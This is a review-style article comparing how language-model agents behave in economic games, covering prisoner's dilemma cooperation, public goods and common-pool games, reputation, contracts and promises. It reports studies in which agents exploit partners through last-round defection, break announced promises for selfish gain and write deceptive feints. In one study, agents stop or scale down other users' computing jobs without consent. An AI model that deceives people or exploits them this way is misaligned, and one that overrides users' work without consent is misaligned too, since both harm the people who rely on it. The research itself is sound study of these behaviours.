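Affonso reports that cooperation fell across four generations of OpenAI's models, from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. But Mini and Nano models differ in size, and the sequence counts GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano as separate steps even though they belong to the same generation. Comparing models of the same size shows the change between generations more clearly.

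| OpenAI line | Cooperation in successive versions |
|---|---|
| Mini | GPT-4o: 50.3%, GPT-4.1: 38.5%, GPT-5: 6.3% |
| Nano | GPT-4.1: 15.1%, GPT-5: 1.5% |
| Full size | GPT-4.1: 53.7%, GPT-5.3: 23.0%, GPT-5.4: 48.4% |

The small models became much less cooperative. The full-size models' cooperation fell and then largely recovered, so the results do not show a steady company-wide decline.

Defection roughly doubled from 49.7% in GPT-4o Mini to 93.7% in GPT-5 Mini, an increase that could badly damage a business relationship. The paper also warns that a company replacing the older model with the newer one would get a model that defects 33 times more often, which is wrong. The 33-fold figure is the fall in cooperation for GPT-5 Nano.

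By contrast, cooperation rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in 2.5 and 56.8% in 3. This trend is easier to trust because the models belong to one product line and took part in the same half of the experiment. In the larger models, however, cooperation fell from 56.2% in Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Affonso calls the developer the main predictor of cooperation. Grouping the 25 published rates by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance between models. Splitting them into only two groups, frontier and cheaper models, accounts for 36%, but the two groups faced different opponents. Rates for OpenAI's models alone range from 1.5% to 53.7%, so knowing the developer helps little in predicting how a particular model will play. Affonso did not vary any model's training, so the cause of the differences is still unknown.

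Bargaining demands did not vary with cooperation in Affonso's data, but the games may have kept those demands similar. In one game, two players each demand a share of 100 tokens at the same time, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. That rule discourages both cooperative and uncooperative models from making large demands.

### Evolutionary tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments with selection between phases. The main tournaments had five phases and began with 24 agents: two copies of each of ten classic strategies, two agents using an OpenAI model and two using a Google model. In each phase, every agent played every other. Strategies that scored well then gained copies for the next phase, and the rest lost copies.

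The prompt told the models to maximise their total score and gave the probability, p, that the match would end after each round. Without the tournament's limit of 30 rounds, a player facing tit-for-tat would expect 3/p points from always cooperating and 5 + (1 − p)/p from always defecting.

| Chance of ending after each round | Always cooperate | Always defect | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
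|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 points | 14 points | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 12 points | 8 points | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 4 points | 5.3 points | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini changed its play when the incentives changed, but GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the tournament where cooperation was least rewarded. In that tournament, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 agents to 16, and GPT-4o mini had no agents left by the third phase. Cooperating did not hurt GPT-4o mini in the 10% tournament, where matches were likely to last. It finished with three agents and Gemini with two.

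The selection rule magnified small differences. After each phase, the provisional number of copies of a strategy was

new number = old number × (its average score per move / mean score)²

The program then rounded the numbers and, if the population was too large, removed agents from the lowest-scoring strategy first. In the 75% tournament, Gemini took over most of the population and GPT-4o mini died out, although their average scores were close, at 2.207 and 2.171 points per move. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a few unlucky matches could have changed the final counts.

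In the last tournament, the two models played against a random player, a statistical program that tries to infer its opponent's strategy, and Claude 3 Haiku. After a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected, Claude cooperated again 62.6% of the time, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4o mini and 9.1% for Gemini. Each type began with four agents. Despite its readiness to cooperate again, Claude finished with five, while Gemini finished with six and GPT-4o mini with three.

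The models also wrote a short explanation for each move. In the 75% tournament, nearly all the sampled Gemini explanations mentioned how soon the match might end. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that such reasoning shaped the models' play, but they did not alter the explanations to see whether the moves would change, so the link remains a correlation.

### Known and unknown endings

If a model plans to exploit its partner in the last round, it should behave differently when it isn't told which round is last. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B each played the prisoner's dilemma against itself and the other four. One version of the prompt specified at least ten rounds, and the other exactly ten.

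When the game was described as lasting at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When it was described as lasting exactly ten, four of the five models still cooperated throughout. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last round of every game, so its earlier play gave its partner no warning.

A single instruction can remove this restraint. In a separate experiment, Pal and colleagues asked the models what they would do after each possible outcome of the previous round. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost always. Telling the models to exploit the other agent as much as possible moved all five towards constant defection. A company that tells its agent to get the best result could therefore make a cooperative model exploitative without meaning to.

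A cooperative strategy can also leave a model open to exploitation. Without such an instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 defected only in the round after a partner had exploited it. It cooperated otherwise, even after both players had defected. Against a player who always defects, this strategy alternates between cooperating and defecting. Over ten rounds with the standard payoffs, the defector earns 30 points, the same as from steady mutual cooperation, while the player using Claude's strategy earns 5.

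The same strategy won 12 of 15 simulated tournaments between the five models' strategies. It did well because the other strategies almost always opened with cooperation and returned it. It would have done very badly in a tournament full of constant defectors.

Other studies with hidden or open endings give less clear evidence of what models understand. In a 15-round prisoner's dilemma in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% to the end. The first version of the paper compared this with the prediction for selfish players when all players know the game's length. The revised version withdraws the comparison because the prompts showed the current round but not the total number of rounds.

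Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, varied the ending of a four-player public goods game, using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models contributed more in open-ended games than in games with a fixed end, but they did not cut their contributions in the final round, even when the prompt identified it as the last. Teo concludes that they distinguish the two types of game without working out what the last round allows.

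Leaving the number of rounds open also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues repeated their four games with an 80% chance of another round. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models' average rose from 0.07 in single games to 0.59. When partners changed every round, the average was only 0.32, although each player could see the new partner's recent moves. Models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, so a history of cooperation gave players little protection against defection.

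### Newer models at the end of a game

The most recent results come from *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, all players face the same risk of losing everything they have kept. Contributing 2 units every round is an equal share of the target.

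Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. In groups that mixed two models, when an equal share from every member in the last round would just reach the target, Qwen contributed nothing in 92% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 0.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna mostly skipped its last contribution only when the group didn't need it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stopped contributing once the group had reached its target.

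Qwen's last move usually hurt Qwen as well as the group, though it looks like an attempt to profit at the group's expense. Suppose the other five players each pay 2 every round. If Qwen also pays in round ten, the group reaches the target of 120 and Qwen keeps 20 units. If it doesn't, the pool stops at 118 and Qwen loses its remaining 22 units with probability p. Its expected payoff is 22 × (1 − p), which exceeds 20 only if p is below about 9%. Huynh and colleagues tested risks from 10% to 90%, so skipping the payment in this situation always lowered Qwen's expected payoff.

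This looks more like a habit tied to the round number than calculated exploitation, though it still harms the other players. The same is true of the last-round defections in Bin Tareaf's altered prisoner's dilemma, which lowered the defector's own payoff.

### Which rankings hold across studies

GPT-4o mini cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash in Affonso's games and in every tournament where Payne and Alloui-Cros tested both. In both studies, GPT-4o mini was also more likely to cooperate after a partner had defected. However, cooperation rates differed widely between the studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in Affonso's games and 85.2% in the 10% tournament.

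Gemini models also adjusted to the expected length of a game in two studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in the evolutionary tournaments. In the experiments by Pal and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less when the chance of the game ending rose, while Claude Sonnet 4 did not change its strategy even when that chance reached 50%.

Late defection by Google's models is less consistent. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro always defected in the last rounds in Affonso's study, but Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in a known last round, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always made its last payment when the group needed it. The studies tested different versions in different games, so they do not contradict one another, but together they rule out a general claim about late defection by Gemini models.

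Claude models' reputation for forgiveness holds only for some versions and some measures. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated in most rounds after a partner had exploited it, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did. The frontier Claude models in Affonso's comparison cooperated after only 4% to 9% of defections.

Payoff rankings are even less certain. In Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games, the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.65 and 0.63, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.62 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.59. The uncertainty on each average was at least 0.12, which is too large to establish a ranking.

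Studies disagree most sharply about Llama 3.3 70B. In Affonso's games it cooperated in 19.9% of rounds, and more often after defection than after cooperation. Pal and colleagues saw it cooperate in every round of every ten-round game, including those with a known end. Affonso pooled ten kinds of game and many opponents, and used a setting that makes answers more varied. Pal and colleagues used only the prisoner's dilemma and cooperative partners, with a setting that kept answers nearly fixed. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but neither study can show which.

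## Groups and populations that share a resource

A player in a two-player game can retaliate against a defector by defecting in return, but in a group the only way to retaliate is often to stop contributing, which hurts the cooperators as much as the free-rider. Free-riders also gain more in larger groups, so models that cooperate in pairs may still exhaust a resource that hundreds of agents share.

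### What group size changes

The four-player public goods game described earlier doubles all contributions and divides the result equally. With n players, a player gets back 2/n of each unit they contribute, which is 0.5 with four players and about 0.03 with 64. The player therefore loses 0.5 per unit in the small group and about 0.97 in the large one, although the group as a whole gains one unit in both cases.

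In a repeated game, a selfish player might still contribute to encourage the others. In a group of four, the player breaks even if the contribution leads to one extra contribution by someone else, but in a group of 64 it has to lead to 31. Retaliation is also weaker in the larger group, because a player who stops contributing lowers each other player's payoff by only 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the group of four.

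### Programs that play for the models

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested groups of up to 256 agents. Asking a model for every move would have been too expensive, so they had each model write its strategy in advance. The model first described a strategy in words, following an instruction to be collective or selfish. It then turned the description into a Python program, which played the game. Each instruction came in four versions, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for the collective one, so the results would not depend on a single word.

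Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 programs for every combination of three games and two instructions, or 9,216 in all. Willis and colleagues replaced programs that failed to run but kept those with poor strategic logic, because that logic is part of how a model behaves.

All three games last 20 rounds. In each round, a player either cooperates or defects, knowing only how many others cooperated in the round before. Players can't communicate or identify a free-rider.

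The first is the public goods game with a multiplier of 2. In the second, a collective-risk game, every player receives 2 units if at least half of the group contributes. Each contributor gives up 1 unit, and contributions beyond that threshold bring no further benefit.

The third game is a common pool that starts with 4 units per player. A restrained player takes 2 units from a full pool and a greedy one takes 4. If everyone is restrained, half of the stock remains and grows back completely, but if everyone is greedy in the first round, nothing remains. A single greedy player shrinks the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four, but by only 0.8% in a group of 64.

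In the public goods game, a typical program that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote under selfish instructions defects in the first and last rounds. In between, it cooperates only if at least half of the other players cooperated in each of the previous two rounds. If fewer than half cooperate two rounds in a row, it defects for the rest of the game. Copies of this program therefore never cooperate with one another. A typical program that Claude wrote under collective instructions starts by cooperating and continues whenever at least half of the others cooperated in the previous round. If fewer did, it cooperates with a lower probability, down to a minimum of 25%.

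Willis and colleagues then ran every program through all 5,461 possible histories of the other players' moves in a shorter game with four players and seven rounds. The table shows how often the programs cooperated under the collective instruction and under the selfish one.

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
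| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

These rates mostly describe how the programs end a game, because 4,096 of the 5,461 histories lead up to the seventh round. Nearly all the selfish programs defect in that round. In earlier rounds of the public goods game, Gemini's selfish programs cooperated far more than those of the other two models, but little of this difference shows in the table.

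Willis and colleagues mixed each model's collective and selfish programs in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They measured welfare efficiency, which scales a group's total payoff from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best). In the public goods game, groups of Gemini programs did well even when every program was selfish. Groups of Claude or GPT programs did much worse once the share of collective programs fell to about 40%, and groups of mostly selfish GPT programs came close to the worst possible total.

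No model was the most reliable in every game. In the collective-risk game, Claude's groups needed about 40% collective programs to do well, GPT's about 45% and Gemini's about 50%. In the common-pool game, Gemini's programs did well in every mixture of four players, but even fully collective groups of 64 reached only 50% efficiency, a failure that testing only small groups would have missed.

### When users copy what pays

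People choose which model to use and what to tell it, and they may copy others who seem to be doing better. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two instructions. In every generation, the users' programs played in randomly formed groups, and each user then compared results with one other user picked at random. The chance of switching to the other user's model and instruction was

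chance of copying = 1 / (1 + e^−(other's payoff − own payoff))

with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. Two users with equal payoffs copy each other half of the time. A user with the worst possible payoff copies one with the best 73% of the time, and the reverse happens 27% of the time. Success therefore gives a setup only a modest advantage in each generation, but the simulation ran for 2,000 generations. There was also a small chance in each generation that a user's model or instruction would change at random.

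The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

| Game | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In groups of 64, players contributed only 4% of the time in the public goods game, where efficiency equals the share of choices that are contributions. These groups scored 23% in the collective-risk game. A group in which nobody ever contributes scores 24%, so the few remaining contributions brought no benefit. In the common-pool game, their efficiency of 15% gave each player about 10 units over the whole game, compared with a best possible result of 42.

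By the end, 65% of users in the large public goods groups and 80% in the large collective-risk groups had adopted GPT-5.4 Mini with a selfish instruction, the most common setup in both. The damage depends on the model as well as the instruction. In small common-pool groups, 44% of users chose a selfish instruction, but most of them used Gemini, whose selfish programs preserve a small pool fairly well.

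Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some, by chance, contain only collective users, who then earn enough for others to copy them. If half of all users are collective, an average of one in 16 groups of four will contain only collective users. This practically never happens in groups of 64, so collective users there nearly always share their gains with free-riders.

The copying rule assumes that users know what others earned and care about nothing else. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores brand loyalty and the cost of switching. Users in the simulation also cannot exclude a free-rider, agree on a quota or tell their agent to earn as much as possible without ruining the pool, and the models cannot rewrite their programs when a resource starts to collapse. Having each user play 16 games per generation instead of four barely changed the results. Changing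 how strongly payoffs affect copying did change them, but larger groups still carried the greater risk. The simulation shows what unrestrained imitation can do and does not forecast any particular market.

### Larger groups and larger populations

Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups while keeping the population at 512. In their collective-risk game, Huynh and colleagues instead kept the groups at six and enlarged the population, and the outcome improved. Players in this game risk losing whatever they kept of their 40 units if the group contributes less than 120.

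An agent that pays less than the others in its group always has a higher expected payoff than they do, even when the shortfall lowers everyone's payoff. Suppose five Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents pay 20 each and a Qwen3-235B agent pays 18, so the pool reaches only 118 and misses its target. If the risk of loss is 90%, Qwen expects to keep 2.2 units and each Gemini agent 2. If these six agents are the whole population, Qwen has the best result and the others tend to copy it. In a larger population, they can also see Gemini agents in successful groups, who kept 20.

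Huynh and colleagues used the measured payoffs of five models to simulate this kind of copying. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed the least relative to the others in its group. At 90% risk, groups of the models that selection favoured would have reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of a model picked at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini when the risk was 50% or 90%, and this shift from Qwen to Gemini already appeared with seven or eight agents. At 10% risk, selection favoured Qwen in both populations.

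A company that ranks agents only against others on the same team could therefore select those that harm the team. Comparing agents across many teams is a better test, although free-riding still gives an agent an advantage within its team.

Almost every Gemini agent paid 2 units in every round whatever the risk, even when there was no risk and the payments protected nothing, so Gemini did not succeed by judging the risk well. When the risk is below 50%, a group keeps more on average if nobody pays. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Luna also paid about the same at every risk above zero. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

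Telling the models that only their own final cash mattered made GPT-5.6 Luna respond to the size of the risk. It then paid an average of 7.7 units at 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%. Claude and Gemini almost stopped paying when there was no risk, but still paid about 20 units at 10% risk.

Fixed habits can also be exploited. Grok 4.20 usually contributed far more than its share, averaging 37.4 of its 40 units even when there was no risk. In a group with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units and let the others cover the rest. Gemini's habit of contributing exactly its fair share caused a different problem, because it left no margin for a partner who contributed less. Groups of six Gemini agents never missed the target, but five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

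### Reputation and punishment

Free-riding is harder when other players can see who is doing it. Vallinder and Hughes (2025), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied reputation in a donor game with three models that are now outdated. Twelve agents running on the same model start with 10 units each. In every round, half of them act as donors and give any amount to a partner, who receives twice as much. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can't expect its partner to repay the gift.

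Donors see what share of its resources a recipient gave in its last turn as donor, what its partner in that turn had given before, and so on, up to three steps back. The extra steps help donors distinguish a selfish agent from one that refused to support a selfish agent, since both gave little in their last turn.

After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the process continues for ten generations. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up richest on average, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. In each model's best run, the average share donors gave rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

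Whether Claude's societies learned to cooperate depended partly on how the first generation behaved. Vallinder and Hughes ran each model five times, and cooperation developed in three of Claude's runs. The first generation gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources in those runs, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. This may point to a threshold for cooperation, but five runs are too few to locate it. When donors could see only one step of the record, cooperation grew less in Claude's societies and Gemini's gains disappeared.

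In another version, a donor could also spend resources to make the recipient lose twice as much. With this option, Claude's societies ended up richer, GPT-4o's changed little and Gemini's ended up much poorer. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%, or about four times across all five runs. Gemini's societies lost wealth because every punishment destroys resources on both sides. The threat of punishment may have been enough to keep Claude's agents generous, but their improvement could also reflect chance differences between runs.

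Selection may not explain the rise in cooperation either. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were less so. If a model tends to rewrite any strategy in a more generous form, cooperation will grow even when the survivors have no advantage. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not test this. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a condition without selection to separate the effect of selection from that of rewriting. However, its agents do not know the rules of their market, so it does not settle the question for the donor game.

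### Strategies that others can read

Reputation depends on past behaviour, which new agents do not have. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), players instead judge one another by their written strategies. A dictator either splits 60 units equally or takes them all, and the choice can depend on what the recipient would do as dictator. Nine short written strategies played every role against one another and against themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies in each pairing and decided what the dictator's strategy required.

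A player who receives v units scores ln(1 + v), so each additional unit adds less than the one before. A dictator who keeps all 60 units scores 4.11, and one who gives half away scores 3.43. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's score by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about 5.07 times as much. If a strategy gets one more player to share with it, the gain outweighs the loss from sharing with five others.

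The winner, Mirror, shares with a recipient only if the recipient would share with it. It scored 59.06 in total. A strategy that always shares scored 48.08, and one that always takes came last with 40.43 because only the strategy that always shares would share with it.

An exploiter could instead take only from those who share unconditionally. To deter this, Glass included a strategy called Chivalry, which treats each recipient as that recipient would treat an unconditional sharer. An exploiter gains 0.68 by taking from a sharer, but every player who follows Chivalry then withholds 3.43 from it. Exploitation therefore yields a net gain only if there are more than 5.07 unconditional sharers for each player who follows Chivalry.

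The Cooperation coalition strategy came very close to this break-even point in the tournament. It does not share with players it classes as overly generous, and it took from five recipients with whom Mirror shared. It gained 3.38 points by doing this but lost the 3.43 that Chivalry withheld, so it finished 0.05 points behind Mirror.

These results depend heavily on the scoring. If players valued money in proportion to its amount, the dictator would lose as much by sharing as the recipient gained, and players would do no better when everyone shared than when everyone took. A company that divides thousands of small sums is closer to this case than to the one Glass studied. The game also assumes that each player follows the strategy it publishes.

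Glass used the models only as judges and did not compare strategies written by different models. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus in 79 of the 81 pairings, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with Opus in 78.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) compared strategies that one model wrote under different objectives. Agents running on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid. Before each of ten matches, an agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous match and revise its own. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

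The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they wrote programs with feints. They still did not score much higher than their opponents. Visible code may have made their tricks easier to counter, but varying the objective does not show whether it did.

### One agent per user or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single agent that serves all the users with teams in which each user has a separate agent. Its 77 shared-resource scenarios cover four settings: a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings.

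In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers share a budget too small to cover all their jobs. The table shows the value of the completed work as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Model | One shared agent | Separate agents, with messages | Separate agents, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Free-riding does not explain most of this gap. In teams of 16, only 10% of Sonnet 5 agents and 25% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents ever did anything, compared with 66% and 82% in teams of four. An inactive agent gains nothing, because it completes no jobs for its own user. Teams also spent much of the budget on work they never finished.

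GPT and Qwen agents stopped or scaled down other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per session. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per session, and Opus 5 never did. Sessions with such takeovers usually achieved more in total than sessions of the same scenario without them. A takeover can therefore benefit the group while wronging one of its members, and a measure of total welfare would count it as an improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the jobs' owners had agreed, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.

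In the fourth setting, an agent can harm someone without trying to. One member of a group makes a special request, such as having just a side dish, or paying extra for shared lodging to save the others money. The shared agent honoured such requests about twice as often as teams of agents did. In 65% to 77% of team sessions, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the message arrived before that agent committed the group in only 47% to 67% of cases.

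Paliskara and colleagues reran sessions in which Claude teams had failed, but blocked the final order until the agent placing it had read its messages. The teams honoured the request in 73% of Opus 5 sessions and 62% of Sonnet 5 sessions, compared with 46% and 30% in unchanged reruns. Letting only one designated agent place the order made almost no difference.

In the clinic, separate Opus 5 agents booked urgent patients in time, and rebooked the patients they displaced, in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for the shared agent. The separate agents' rate rose to 95.3% with rules that told them to book an urgent patient the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call.

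### Rules that restrain free-riding and what they cost

Giving one agent responsibility for the whole resource can work well. In the computing setting, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and told it to put the most valuable work first. Claude teams of four and eight then achieved more than the single shared agent. In the merge queue, teams of four reached 97% of the best possible value when a lead began by dropping the least important change and all the agents knew the order of priority. This disadvantaged the user whose change the lead dropped. A lead that also has a stake in the resource is riskier. Kings with such a stake emptied Borah's common pool.

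Players can also give up some of their freedom voluntarily. Tewolde and colleagues tested mediators and contracts in four social dilemmas, including a public goods game with three players. Each player gets 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, while a lone free-rider gets 2. A mediator chooses for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows. It could, for example, contribute for all three players if they all delegate and for none otherwise. A player who doesn't delegate in order to free-ride then gets 1 instead of 2.

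A contract moves money between players. A lone free-rider gains 0.5 by not contributing, so a contract that makes the free-rider pay the others more than 0.5 removes the temptation. Tewolde and colleagues found that mediators and contracts produced more cooperation than repeated play or reputation did. When they simulated selection, with successful models becoming more common, cooperation under these rules increased over time. In the large groups that Willis and colleagues studied, no rule made cooperation profitable, and selection reduced it.

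The effect of a contract depends on its terms. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) described five such arrangements to six models in 1,535 two-player scenarios, including arms races and medical decisions. A mediator that recommended an action to each player raised the share of choices that were best for the pair from 62% to 93%. Contracts raised it by only 3 percentage points. These contracts fixed what a player would do, whereas those that Tewolde and colleagues tested changed what each player would earn.

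Fixing one player's action can even encourage exploitation. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, but both do worst if neither swerves. When the models read in a contract that the other driver would swerve, they often went straight, and crashes rose from 6% to 38%.

These rules might not work as well in large groups, which need them most. Tewolde and colleagues tested them with only two or three players, and Cobben and colleagues with two. A mediator that requires everyone to delegate is more likely to fail as the group grows. If each player independently delegates 95% of the time, everyone delegates 86% of the time in a group of three but only 4% of the time in a group of 64. The mediator could require fewer players to delegate, but those who stay out could then free-ride on the rest.

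## Promises, lies and other talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, doesn't bind the sender and doesn't change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can promise to cooperate and then defect on a partner who believed the promise. A selfish partner would ignore it, because a player who planned to defect would promise the same thing.

Cheap talk is more useful when players' interests overlap. Two people who want to meet gain nothing by lying about where they will be. In most games, some false statements hurt the listener and others don't, so the number of lies is a poor measure of exploitation without a record of who gained from them.

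### When breaking a promise helps everyone

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games and recorded who gained. Three to five players played each game once. Four of the games were the diner's dilemma, the El Farol bar game, a public goods game and a common-pool game about a lake with fish. In the fifth, the volunteer's dilemma, volunteers get 0 and the other players get 1, but everyone loses 5 if nobody volunteers. In the sixth, called weakest link, effort lowers a player's own payoff, and the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group.

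Shi and colleagues told each model in the prompt what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. Because the models did not write their own promises, they all had the same opportunities to break one. The researchers asked each question five times and used the most common answer. They then sorted the broken promises into four types, assuming that the other players kept theirs.

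| Type | Model's own payoff | Outcome for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Better or unchanged |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse |
| Altruistic | Falls or stays the same | Better |
| Sabotaging | Falls or stays the same | Worse or unchanged |

In one example, three fishers can each catch up to five fish. If the total exceeds nine, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. The model has promised to catch two, and the other two fishers have announced four each.

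| Model catches | Total catch | Model gets | Each other fisher gets | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | Altruistic |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4 | Win-win |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Promise kept |
| 3 to 5 | 11 to 13 | 0 | 0 | No change |

A broken promise is not always exploitative. If the model keeps its promise here, it ruins all three fishers, whereas breaking it by catching only one fish saves the lake and leaves everyone better off.

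To compare games that offer different opportunities, Shi and colleagues calculated an exploitation rate for each type:

exploitation rate = broken promises of that type / situations in which that type was possible

The example adds one to the denominator of the win-win rate whether the model catches one fish or keeps its promise, but it adds one to the numerator only if the model catches one fish. The example does not affect the selfish rate, because no catch would benefit the model at the group's expense. Despite its name, the measure captures exploitation of other players only when applied to selfish promise-breaking.

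### Promises broken for gain

The models broke their promises in 56.6% of situations. They took win-win opportunities 72.9% of the time, selfish ones 38.4%, altruistic ones 27.7% and sabotaging ones 19.3%.

The diner's dilemma and the public goods game give the clearest evidence of exploitation, because a player who breaks a promise for profit in these games always harms the other players. The table covers groups of five. The last two columns show the published rates of selfish promise-breaking divided by the share of situations that allowed it, which is one half in the diner's dilemma and five sixths in the public goods game.

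| Model | All promises broken, six games | Selfish opportunities taken, diner's dilemma | Selfish opportunities taken, public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5 nano | 57% | 100% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | 80% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60% | 100% | 25% |
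| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 20% | 43% |
| Qwen3-30B | 25% | 40% | 0% |

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B broke promises about equally often, but Qwen took every selfish opportunity in these two games, while Llama took fewer than half. Most of Llama's broken promises in the diner's dilemma were altruistic, since it announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which lowered its own payoff. The figures for the diner's dilemma are rough because each is based on only five situations.

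The overall selfish rate of 38.4% is lower than most of these figures, probably because it includes games in which models almost never broke promises selfishly. The paper also reports a few selfish catches in games with four fishers. These should be impossible under its payoffs, because a fisher who makes the lake collapse gets nothing.

### Promises that models wrote themselves

A model might take a promise more seriously if it made the promise itself. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Lie*, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in similar five-player, ten-round games. In each round, the agents wrote private plans, made public announcements in turn, and then chose their actions.

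In groups where all five diners ran on the same model, GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their promises and Llama agents broke 98.4%. The GPT-5.2 agents defected, announcing the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one, and each earned 2.00 per round. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but cooperated by ordering the cheap one, and each earned 2.99, almost the 3.00 they would have earned by fully cooperating.

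Agents could also be honest without cooperating. The Claude agents all broke their promises in the first round, but did so in only 6% to 28% of cases in each later round. They still earned about 2.00 per round, because they had mostly switched to announcing the expensive dish before ordering it.

A single Llama agent did badly in mixed groups. When it announced first, it averaged 0.82 per round among four GPT agents, which earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as cheap talk.

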